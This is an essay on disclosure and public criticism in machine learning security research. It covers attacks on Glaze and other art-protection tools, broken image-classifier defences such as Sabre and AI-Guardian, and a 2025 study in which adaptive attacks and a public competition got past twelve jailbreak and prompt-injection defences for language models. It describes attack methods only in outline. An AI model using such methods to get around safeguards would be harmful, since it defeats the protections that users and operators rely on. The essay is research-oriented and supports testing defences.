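If Glaze worked perfectly, annotators would prefer the forgery made from protected art close to 0% of the time. If it did nothing, they would choose at random and prefer that forgery about 50% of the time.

With the ordinary script and no countermeasure, forgeries from Glaze-protected art already won 30% of comparisons with forgeries from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%, because a forgery from protected art can win only if it succeeds or the forgery from unprotected art fails, which happened in 6% and 4% of cases respectively. Noisy upscaling raised the median rate to about 40%. For most of the artists, a forger who tried all four methods and kept the best image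 did as well as with unprotected art.

The gap between 10% and 30% is only a rough measure of how far the designers had overestimated Glaze, because the two teams asked different questions of different people. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of tools they relied on. The team argues that ordinary people's judgement matters too, because they are the ones who buy pictures.

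Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against Glaze, whose code was closed, and against Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, whose code was public. Closed code therefore gave Glaze no visible advantage against this attack, which needs only the protected pictures. Secrecy might still slow down an attacker trying to exploit details of how Glaze works.

### The team's reply and later attacks

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools before they published. Carlini (2024) explains in *Why I attack* that they did not wait for a fix because nobody can update pictures already online. The Glaze team thanked them for the rigorous test and the advance notice, and confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of the protection of version 1 and some of that of version 2.0. It added that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, but that smooth, flat styles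 are more exposed.

The Glaze team first tested its own version of noisy upscaling, which produced worse images than the code Hönig and colleagues later sent. The team had also received the code for an earlier attack, IMPRESS, and used it in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) to point out several limitations. So the team has twice checked a claim about Glaze by running other people's code, but outsiders cannot run Glaze's code to check the team's claims.

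The two sides disagree about whether a breakable tool is worth offering. The Glaze team takes Hönig and colleagues to be arguing that imperfect protection is worse than none, and replies that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. Hönig and colleagues make a narrower argument, that artists cannot rely on such tools and that a false sense of safety may lead some to post work they would otherwise have kept back. Who is right depends on what artists would do without Glaze. An illustrator who has to post a portfolio to find customers loses little by treating the pictures first, but someone who posts only because Glaze seems safe is worse off when it fails.

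The comparison with virus scanners also has a weakness, because a new scanner protects a computer from the day of the update, but an improved Glaze does nothing for copies of pictures that others have already saved. The Glaze team released version 2.1 to resist noisy upscaling and expects artists to treat their pictures again. Hönig and colleagues answer that older versions of the pictures may survive in web archives. Their forgeries needed only 18 pictures per artist, so a forger does not have to find many.

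Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) attacked Glaze without needing its source code, because anyone who can download a protection tool can make examples to learn from. In *LightShed*, they used publicly available protection tools to generate altered pictures, then trained a model to recognise and remove the alterations. The model detected 99.98% of pictures treated with NightShade and raised no false alarms on untreated ones. They report that the method also works against Glaze.

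Such attacks are also getting easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models now defeat these protections, and its authors expect the threat to grow as the models improve.

### Which reasons survive a limited release

Researchers who fear that others will publish first on their data only need to delay its release. They can deposit the data in an archive that opens the files on a fixed date, and finish their next paper before then. A vague promise to share later does not work as well. Olszewski and colleagues found papers that still promised future code or linked to an empty repository, sometimes years after publication.

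A lack of time is harder to overcome. Delaying release does not reduce the work, and releasing on request adds to it, because someone has to answer each message. A partial release helps more. For an image defence, the trained model and a short script to run it are enough for a serious attack, so researchers don't have to tidy the training code.

Privacy and copyright are good reasons to withhold data, but rarely to withhold the code as well. Giving vetted testers access can help, but delaying release doesn't, because the people in a photograph will have the same interest in privacy next year. For two of the 2022 USENIX papers, only the conference's reviewers received the sensitive user data, so they could check the results but nobody else could. Hönig and colleagues offer the pictures from their experiments to researchers who ask. Since so few researchers in the request studies kept their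 promises, it is safer to let an archive or a committee decide who gets access.

A company can protect its trade secrets by letting outsiders test a model under contract. But if the company chooses the testers and can veto publication, readers have little more reason to trust the result than if it had run the test itself.

Any release that lets others properly test a defence also leaves open the possibility that they will break it. If authors share too little for anyone to attack the defence, they haven't shared enough to support their claim. Critics can make a break less damaging by telling the authors privately before publishing, which gives them time to check the criticism and correct their own work.

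The Glaze team wants to slow down forgers, which is a reason to keep the code from the public but a weak reason to keep it from testers who agree not to share it. Those testers could look for weaknesses that outsiders might otherwise find only after artists had posted more work. Secrecy also protects little while anyone can download the application. The team runs an invitation-only web version, WebGlaze, for artists without powerful computers. If that were the only version, forgers would find it harder to make examples of protected images, but every artist would have to upload unprotected work to the team's servers. The downloadable application avoids this because it runs offline.

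## The case for breaking published defences in public

Someone who breaks a defence can tell its designers privately, or publish the attack and name the defence. Researchers who favour publishing argue that other people may rely on the defence, that conference reviewers often miss flaws in how a defence was tested, and that a working attack can settle a dispute that argument can't.

### Who needs to know

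If a researcher reports a broken defence only to its designers, other readers of the paper will go on believing its reported results, and some will copy the method or compare their own work with it. A general warning about weak testing doesn't help them much, because it doesn't identify which results to discard.

In 2018 such a mistake could hardly hurt anyone outside research because, as Carlini recalls in the 2024 essay *Why I attack*, almost nobody was really using machine learning models. Now companies offer filters meant to protect chatbots, and artists use tools such as Glaze. Publishing an attack quickly matters most when nobody can undo the failure. If a hospital publishes encrypted patient records and someone later breaks the encryption, the hospital can't recall the copies. Carlini publishes attacks on privacy schemes of this kind as soon as possible, because a newly proposed scheme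 has no users and every day of delay gives somebody a chance to adopt it.

Reviewers can't catch every bad test of a defence before publication. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini estimated that the three main machine learning conferences had each just received between fifty and a hundred papers on defences. Few people know how to judge the tests in these papers, so some papers inevitably go to reviewers who don't.

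AI-Guardian, a defence published at the 2023 IEEE S&P conference, passed peer review with claims that any reader could have ruled out. Its designers reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, succeeded only about 30% of the time, though a change of 1 is enough to replace the image with any other. They also reported that the classifier withstood an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains almost all of a handwritten digit. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) showed that the defence added no robustness. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, following Carlini's instructions.

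Even when a reader spots a fault, designers may disagree. Carlini observes that critics in most sciences can then only complain and hope that someone listens, whereas in security they can break the thing, which can settle the disagreement. One defence that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined in 2018 resized each image at random and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers had tested it with an attack on a handful of fixed resizing and border patterns, which left an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set of patterns as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would even converge. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random patterns, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

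### Nine defences in 2018

A critic who attacks one defence may have picked an easy target. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by examining the defences accepted by ICLR in 2018 whose designers claimed safety against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. This criterion excluded one defence whose designers claimed protection only against attackers who can't see inside the model. They also left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs, which left nine. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers did not consider a defence but argued was hard to evade.

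Seven of the nine defences depended on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. The gradient that an attacker would normally follow is missing, random or useless, so standard attacks fail even though images that fool the model still exist. Thermometer encoding has no gradient to follow. Random resizing gives the attacker a different gradient each time. PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before the model classifies it, uses such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy under attack and thought it impractical to attack the cleaning step and the classifier together. Athalye and colleagues did so and cut accuracy to 9%.

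"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences and broke six completely and one partly. The partly broken one was Defense-GAN, where the attack succeeded on only 45% of images. The other two held up. One was the adversarial training method from Mądry's group, and the other was a variant of it whose designers had claimed only about 16% accuracy, against pixel changes half as large. They had tested it with a strong attack and reported the modest result, so critics had nothing to correct. Testing a group of defences in public can therefore also show which claims deserve trust, as it did for the Mądry group's method, which later became the field's standard reference.

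The team tested every defence under its designers' own threat model and consulted the designers. In the paper, they report one group's comment that its defence might be stronger against an attacker who lacked some details of how it worked, and they thank six of the researchers whose work they criticize for discussing their defences. They also published the attack code and their own versions of all nine defences, so designers could check the reconstructions for errors.

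### Thirteen defences in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether these tests were good enough.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) examined thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. If two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team took only one. The sample therefore can't show what share of all published defences would fail. However, the team chose the thirteen before attacking them and reported on every one, so it did not drop any that proved hard to break.

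Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences using existing techniques. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most turned out to be no more robust than an ordinary model. The team found that designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. They put part of the blame on critics, who had usually published only the final, successful attack, so designers could copy it but couldn't see how it was developed. For each defence, the team therefore described how they developed their attack, starting with their first guesses about likely weak points. Publishing an attack this way can teach other designers how to test their defences, which a private message to one team can't do.

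The critics wrote to all the designers before submitting the paper, and the twelve teams that replied confirmed that the attacks worked. These designers had reason to look for mistakes in the criticism, so their agreement is good evidence that it was accurate. The critics also limited their claims, saying that the original tests were inadequate but leaving open whether better versions of the same ideas might improve robustness. One of the four critics, Mądry, had designed a defence that was itself tested in the 2018 study and survived.

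### Twelve defences for language models in 2025

When researchers turned to chatbots, many went back to weaker tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve recent, well-known defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, email or other text the model reads on a user's behalf. The team chose defences that work in different ways. Some add protective instructions, some retrain the model, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

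*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. None withstood the team's attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers of MetaSecAlign, for instance, had reported 2%, and the new figure was 96%. PIGuard, a filter that resisted somewhat better than its rivals, still let through 71% of attacks. These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team used each one's original test where it could, and the tests differ.

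The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences. Together, the competitors succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated attack succeeded on 69%. Automated testing alone would have missed many of these failures.

Nasr and colleagues blame the defences' failures on the designers' habit of testing against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. They consider such tests worse than those used for image defences a decade earlier. The lessons from that earlier work had been published, but the new designers had mostly not applied them, so perhaps each generation learns them only when its own defences fail.

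The argument that users may be relying on a defence is much stronger here than it was in 2018. One of the twelve, Model Armor, is a Google product, and the attacks got past it more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper USENIX Security accepted for 2026, include several employees of Google and Google DeepMind, so some of them were criticising their own employer's product. They acknowledge that someone could misuse their methods, but think it more dangerous to let companies deploy defences that only look sound. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They told the companies whose models they used in the competition about its purpose and scope.

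Researchers now treat the three studies as a single line of work. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of the guardrails that make chatbots refuse harmful requests, places itself in that line but identifies an error that no stronger attack would reveal. Designers whose defence survives a serious attack may still have measured the wrong thing. With the same attack, prompts and judge, a guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text the testers let the guardrail read.

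Defence researchers also complain of a double standard. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and attacks and to leave the model useful. The complaint is fair where attack papers exaggerate how dangerous an attack is in practice. It has less force against a break in the strict sense, where critics accept the conditions set by the defence's designers, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

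### The Sabre case

Each of the three studies criticized the work of many teams. In 2024 Carlini criticized a single paper, *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), and the exchange with its authors went badly. *Sabre* presented a defence that filters adversarial noise out of an image and reconstructs the image before classification. The IEEE S&P conference accepted the paper a year after accepting AI-Guardian.

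The grey-square calculation rules out the accuracy of over 60% reported for the defence Sabre. On another test, Diallo and Patras reported 83% accuracy on ordinary images and 94% on images under attack. They explained that the filter improves accuracy by removing noise. Carlini replied that an attacker could do better by leaving the images alone, so the attacks in their test must have been weaker than no attack.

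Diallo and Patras had published their code, so Carlini could look for the cause. When a defence has no usable gradient, testers often substitute an approximate one, as Athalye and colleagues did to break thermometer encoding. The Sabre test code made this substitution where it didn't belong, which misled the attack. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed the one line responsible, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Carlini said in *The Adversarial Mind*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that breaking Sabre had taken an hour or two.

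Carlini told Diallo and Patras about the bug. They answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version with an extra component, not mentioned in their paper, that rounds the pixel values. They argued that the omission was acceptable because the component wasn't fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepts that released code may have bugs, especially when authors have just tidied it for publication, but he rejects this explanation. If the defence fails without the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component isn't needed, Sabre should have survived the first attack. His objection seems sound, and a reader who rebuilt Sabre from the paper would have built something that didn't work.

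The new component also had a bug: the test code left out the approximate gradient where it was needed. Carlini broke the defence again by changing one line. Diallo and Patras then said that their fix needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Over the next six weeks, Carlini emailed them six times to ask for the code, a description of the change, or the place where the paper explained it, but received none of these. He then appealed to the conference's programme chairs, the academics who run its review process, but several exchanges with them also produced nothing.

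On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, Carlini released the attack paper and a blog post about the affair. Diallo and Patras sent their new code three weeks later. It changed about 300 lines, and the paper again did not describe the changes. Carlini broke the new code by disabling one line.

Most of what is known about the designers' reasoning comes from Carlini's reports, and they may have had good reasons for their silence that Carlini didn't know. Even so, anyone can run the code, and whether the three attacks work doesn't depend on who behaved well. If Diallo and Patras had kept the code private, Carlini could still have shown that one of their figures was impossible, but not that the true accuracy was 0%. Releasing it made that correction possible, but also made their embarrassment much greater.

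The exchange also shows that a break may not end a dispute. Each attack broke one version of Sabre, and each time the designers responded with a new version. Athalye and colleagues had already written in 2018 that designers who change a defence after a test need to run a new adaptive attack on the changed version. If the designers don't, the work falls to the critic, who can't do it without the new code.

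### What critics owe the designers

Researchers who break defences in public still warn the designers first. Carlini bases how long to wait before publishing on whether anyone can fix the problem. If a company can repair a system for all its users at once, he thinks the critic should give it time. His team gave OpenAI 90 days to stop an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. As a student at the University of California, Berkeley, he found a way to change other students' enrolment records and kept it secret for four years, because the people who had built the system had left, nobody could repair it, and students had to use it.

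Carlini thinks that if nobody can repair the damage, it is better to publish at once so that fewer people come to depend on the system. The Glaze attack was published quickly for this reason. Most research defences are prototypes without users, so their designers get a chance to check the criticism for errors but no long delay. Carlini did email the Sabre team for six weeks, but this was to make sure that the attack addressed the version they were defending.

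Critics should also publish their attack code, as the 2018 and 2020 teams did, so that the designers can catch a false accusation. A critic who asks others for their code can hardly refuse to share their own. Critics should object only to what the designers claimed. They shouldn't attack a defence under conditions its designers never said it would withstand, or treat a failed test as proof that the idea is worthless.

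Carlini also considers how secure the other person's job is. Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze project, had criticized Carlini on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini took the messages to mean that people who publish attacks don't care whom they affect, and answered Zhao by name in *Why I attack*. In a marginal note, Carlini justifies naming Zhao by pointing out that Zhao has tenure. This implies that a doctoral student, who still has to find a job, should get gentler treatment. The post about Sabre never names the designers, whether or not for this reason, and it directs much of its blame at the conference that accepted the paper. But anyone can quickly find the names, because a useful break has to make clear which paper it concerns.

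### The advice not to post

Several people Carlini respects advised against publishing the post about Sabre. Carlini expected to make no friends by publishing it and concedes that there might have been a more productive way, but argues that other ways had been tried. Carlini had written several papers on how to test defences, including one meant to help reviewers, and had contacted Sabre's designers and then the programme chairs.

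Diallo and Patras sent nothing usable in the six weeks before the post, then sent the new code three weeks after it. The timing suggests the post may have prompted them, though they had said they were working on a fix and might have finished it anyway. The post did not change what happened at the conference, which was over by the time the code arrived.

The colleagues' advice is more persuasive about the post than about the attack paper. It would have been wrong to leave Sabre's figures uncorrected, but the paper was enough to correct them. The post added sarcasm, including a comparison with an absurd proof in computer science, which did not strengthen the evidence. But unlike the paper, it also explained plainly how to spot an impossible claim, for people who might review the next defence. An invented example would have taught the same check without hurting anyone, but it would have been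 less convincing, because readers could have doubted that a leading conference would accept such a paper, especially two years in a row.

Carlini's larger complaint is that so few other people do this work. By May 2024 Carlini had broken more than thirty published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. Carlini believes that papers with Carlini's name on them had broken more image-classifier defences than all other papers combined. Hundreds of people could do the same, according to Carlini, but hardly any rush to test the defences that top conferences accept. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that experts who know a defence is easy to break seldom write a paper saying so, and other people never find out. When so much of the checking depends on one person, a defence may go untested because that person is busy or bored.

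The post therefore ends with a standing offer. If one of the four leading security conferences accepts a defence against adversarial examples, and someone sends Carlini a working attack before Carlini's own appears, Carlini will buy them dinner at the next conference they both attend. Malware detectors, deepfake detectors and other defences that merely use machine learning don't qualify. Carlini asks people to test carefully and not to rush, and will probably still buy dinner for a good paper that arrives second. A dinner is a small reward for work that may antagonise a future reviewer, so the offer will mostly appeal to people who, like Carlini, already enjoy breaking defences.

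## The case for restraint in public criticism

The advice to Carlini concerned a single blog post, but the wider case for restraint applies to any criticism posted on a personal website or social media, where no independent expert checks it first.

### Disputes without a referee

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for restraint in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They call blog and social media arguments over flawed papers "digital frontier justice". An author with many followers can win such an argument without better evidence. Disagreements turn into personal attacks, and onlookers can no longer tell a technical objection from a grudge. Researchers who don't use these platforms have no say, and the posts may disappear because no archive has to keep them.

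Sceptical readers could run a published attack themselves, but hardly anyone does. Most people see only a figure such as 0% accuracy and a name they recognise, and a well-known critic's reputation probably persuades more of them than the code does.

Informal criticism can damage people whose work was sound if the accusation is false. Even when an objection is valid, researchers can ignore it until attention moves on, because their paper passed peer review and the objection did not.

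Doctoral students probably have the most to lose from public criticism. A student may have only two papers, and a hiring committee that searches for the student's name will find a post criticizing one of them. This harm is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted such cases. Schaeffer and colleagues worry about other junior researchers, who build on flawed work. These researchers can lose months, and others may blame their skill when they fail to reproduce a famous laboratory's result. Concern for junior researchers is therefore a reason both to go easy on people and to correct results quickly.

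Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and that each story probably has another side. They were the critics in several of the disputes they describe.

### A refutation with a bug

Even the field's most experienced critics make mistakes. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), then at Google DeepMind, proposed a defence for image classifiers in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It copies each small photograph at four resolutions, adds noise and slight shifts, and classifies the copies together. It also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

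If the defence averaged these predictions, an attacker could succeed by pushing one layer to an extreme score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead rescale the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. For each class they then take the median score, or one at a fixed rank below the top. They borrowed the idea from auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest price.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value and without training on adversarial examples. The CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 points above the best earlier result. They also presented the work at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. But AutoAttack is unreliable on defences that use randomness, so confirming the figures required an adaptive attack.

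In a November 2024 paper, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that a defense's randomness and its method of combining scores hid the gradient from ordinary attacks. They reported that their own attack cut the defense's accuracy almost to zero.

Fort tried to reproduce the attack with a program that recorded how far each image had moved, and got different results. As Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, the cause was in the critics' private code. Their attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round should have kept the image within 8/255 of the original, but the code measured the change from the previous round's output. If $x_0$ is the original image, $x_n$ the image after round $n$, and $\epsilon$ the limit, then the code enforced only

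$$\|x_n - x_{n-1}\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad\text{which allows}\quad \|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \le n\,\epsilon$$

where the double bars stand for the largest change to any colour value. Fort measured changes of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 steps out of 255 after the first four rounds. After 20 rounds they could reach 160. That is more than half the scale, enough for the grey-square attack that defeats any classifier.

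Jie Zhang agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on 10 December. Two days later Tramèr wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." Schaeffer and colleagues, who cite the case as a warning, write that the critics discovered the errors themselves, but Fort's account, which gives dates and quotes Zhang's email, shows that one of the defence's designers found the bug.

Both sides ended up with weaker claims. With the limit enforced, Fort measured just over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a large version of the defence, and called the figure preliminary. The critics corrected their attack and still concluded that the defence was not robust, but they now reported that the attack cut accuracy from 48% to 14% instead of almost to zero. They had tested a smaller demonstration model from a public notebook, so their result and Fort's can both be right. Both are far below the roughly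 43% that the best earlier model had reached.

Fort also questions what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two altered photographs and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same labels as the fooled model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If people see a road too, the model has hardly made a mistake. Two pictures with few labels to choose from are weak evidence, but they raise a fair doubt about whether a change of 8/255 always preserves the content of an image.

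Anyone who has the altered images can find a bug like this in minutes by comparing them with the originals, and a referee could do so before publication. But even without formal review, the claim stood for only about three weeks before the critics admitted the error, while a conference review would have taken months.

### What a critic can do now

Schaeffer and colleagues consider several options, including posting online, and find them all unsatisfactory. Many critics say little or nothing. The researcher Keller Jordan found that the designers of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned rival. Jordan thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this and reported it only on Twitter.

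Others criticize published work only when the damage is too large to ignore. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Many of the claimed improvements were not real, and some of the papers were six years old by then.

A critic can also comment on submissions to ICLR, which posts them on a public review site. Schaeffer wrote there that one 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the submission, but the conference overruled the chair and selected the paper for a special presentation. Even when conference staff take a comment seriously, it may not change the outcome, and few readers of the published paper will look for the comment.

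Smaller journals offer proper review but fewer readers. The online journal Distill published *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply to a well-known 2019 paper on why adversarial examples exist. The reply has about 2% as many citations as the original. People cite the original for many reasons, so the citation gap overstates the difference in readership, but a reader of the original could easily never hear of the reply.

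Main conference tracks accept some refutations, such as "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" at ICML in 2018. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers have a harder time getting accepted, because reviewers often don't care about the work under attack or have ties to the people who did it. Most refutations of adversarial defences that conferences accepted covered many defences at once. A critic who has found one bug in one paper has a much weaker submission, even if the bug invalidates the paper.

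Journals have editors who can attach a correction to a flawed article or retract it. The largest machine learning conferences have no such editors after the event and leave it to authors to correct or withdraw their own papers.

### The proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a separate track for refutations and critiques. They published the proposal in the NeurIPS position paper track, which accepted 40 of the 496 papers it considered (NeurIPS, 2025). Acceptance shows that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but it doesn't commit the conference to adopting the proposal.

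They chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a paper's experiments can be reproducible while its conclusion is wrong. Their example is a group of papers predicting that AI models would decay as they trained on the output of earlier models. The experiments worked, but they assumed each new model would learn only from the latest model's output, with all older data discarded. When several of the critics kept the older data, most of the decay disappeared.

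Reviewers would judge submissions by four criteria. A critique would have to be rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check. It would have to address something central to the original paper, so complaints about missing credit or minor details would not qualify. It would have to be constructive, professional in tone, and about the research instead of the researchers. The last criterion, significance, depends partly on how influential the criticised work is. That would spare most students with little-known papers, but it would also leave many small errors uncorrected.

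These rules would have required removing the sarcasm from the post about Sabre, but not the attack itself. Schaeffer and colleagues released a sample submission with their proposal. It reanalyses a paper selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, using that paper's evidence and code, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support the main claim.

Under the proposal from Schaeffer and colleagues, reviewers would check whether the original authors knew of the objections and had had a fair chance to respond, and the original authors could publish a reply, as many journals allow. Schaeffer and colleagues also want to invite them into the review itself "in a unique capacity". They don't specify what that would be, which matters because they also complain that reviewers with ties to criticised work tend to oppose its critics, and nobody has closer ties than the original authors. It would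 be safer to print the original authors' reply beside the critique and set a deadline for it, without giving them a vote in the review. Without a deadline, they could delay a valid refutation by promising new code.

Schaeffer and colleagues see two main dangers in the track. It could attract petty or hostile submissions, including coordinated campaigns against highly cited authors. It could also give official standing to refutations that are themselves wrong, as the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was. They propose strict standards and several rounds of exchange between critics and reviewers, which would catch many errors but also slow the process and demand more from reviewers. They also describe a shortage of qualified reviewers, with NeurIPS receiving over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier.

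### What NeurIPS introduced instead

In 2026 NeurIPS adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge as an official track. Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR in 2018 as an experiment in which researchers, many of them students, tried to reproduce published results. NeurIPS explains in its announcement, *MLRC 2026*, that such studies rarely meet the field's usual standard of novelty, and that a careful failure to reproduce a result is worth as much as a confirmation.

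NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviews. A committee then checks whether it suits the track. Studies must examine papers published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals. Studies that extend a result to new settings, or that use AI to replicate papers, are also welcome.

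| | Proposed refutations track | NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do a paper's claims, assumptions and conclusions hold? | Do published results repeat, and do they extend to new settings? |
| Papers open to criticism | Influential machine learning papers, with no date limit | Papers from leading machine learning venues since 2025 |
| Review | By the conference, under special criteria | By TMLR, then a light check by the track's committee |
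| Original authors | A part in the review and a public reply | No set role |
| Publication | In the conference's own track, linked to the criticised paper | In TMLR, with a presentation at NeurIPS |

An attack that breaks a defence can fit the NeurIPS track if its author presents it as a test of the reported robust accuracy. A paper arguing that a correct result supports a different conclusion would fit less easily. The date limit excludes "Ensemble everything everywhere". Sabre is ineligible both because it appeared in 2024 and because it appeared at a security conference. Many defences that people have publicly broken are too old for the track.

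TMLR's review protects criticised authors from some mistaken criticism, and the NeurIPS track lets careful critics present their work at a major conference. But NeurIPS doesn't require critics to contact the original authors, and the call for papers doesn't provide for a link from the criticised paper to the study. The first papers will be presented in Sydney in December 2026, so it is too early to say how many of them refute earlier work.

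### Criticism by AI agents

Refereeing has also become harder because AI agents can now produce criticism in bulk. In July and August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the website AlphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), participants published a log of each attempt, and an automated judge checked it. The first 750 people to sign up and apply could get $20 of computing credit, which is too little to repeat most large experiments in full.

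Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and marked at least one as false or contested in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about one in nine. In each of these cases, either at least one team was wrong or the teams tested different things.

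A critic who has broken one defence can write to its designers and wait for an answer. People who examine two thousand papers in under three weeks would struggle to do that for each one, and about 500 papers now have a public record of failure based on an automated verdict. It would be fairer to present such a verdict as a reason for closer examination than as a refutation.

Carefully designed checks by agents can be accurate. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues describe one in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their agent compared 100 papers with their code, and a second pass tried to disprove each of its complaints. It still reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could get. Eleven researchers then judged 120 of these findings and rejected 1.7% as incorrect, or 10% when they included trivial ones. Most of the findings concerned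 missing code or code that differed from the paper's description, which are easier to judge correctly than whether a defence works. The team suggests that authors run the tool before they submit, so that they can fix errors in private.

### Whether the field rewards attacks over defences

Restraint would also matter more if researchers who build defences were already at a disadvantage. Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (not the Jie Zhang of the refutation) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that they are. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy by main contribution and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 in security venues (189 to 90), but by only 1.12 to 1 in AI venues (332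 to 297).

Zhang offers several explanations. Every new model gives attackers another target, so they can easily find something novel to report. A new attack keeps its prestige as a discovery even after it stops working, while people regard a defence as a temporary repair. Researchers may be able to show a weakness using only a laboratory, but building a working defence may require changes to a whole product. Companies also publish little about their own defences, so the literature probably leaves some out.

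The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure what reviewers chose to cite, as Zhang acknowledges. One article on attacks against models that outsiders can only query cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Zhang's figures for all 16 articles, including duplicates, total 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Without the first of these two articles the ratio falls to 1.10 to 1, and without the second it rises to 1.92 to 1. The choice of review topics therefore affects the result about as much as any preference in the field.

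The argument also doesn't fit NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish most of the disputed image defences. Among the cited papers from these conferences, defences outnumber attacks, with 0.82, 0.84 and 0.95 attack papers per defence paper respectively. The excess of attack papers at AI venues comes largely from computer vision conferences such as CVPR, where the ratio is 4.64 to 1. Zhang's complaint is most convincing at the leading security conferences, where attacks outnumber defences by between 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS and 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. Even there, reviewers may prefer attacks or simply receive more of them, and finding out which would require comparing acceptance rates for both kinds of paper.

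Zhang also considers whether an excess of attacks might be healthy, since researchers must know how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang thinks this no longer explains the excess in areas that researchers have studied for years. Among the papers Zhang cites, the excess began around 2016 and peaked in 2021. It then shrank, but Zhang attributes this to review articles taking time to catch up with new work.

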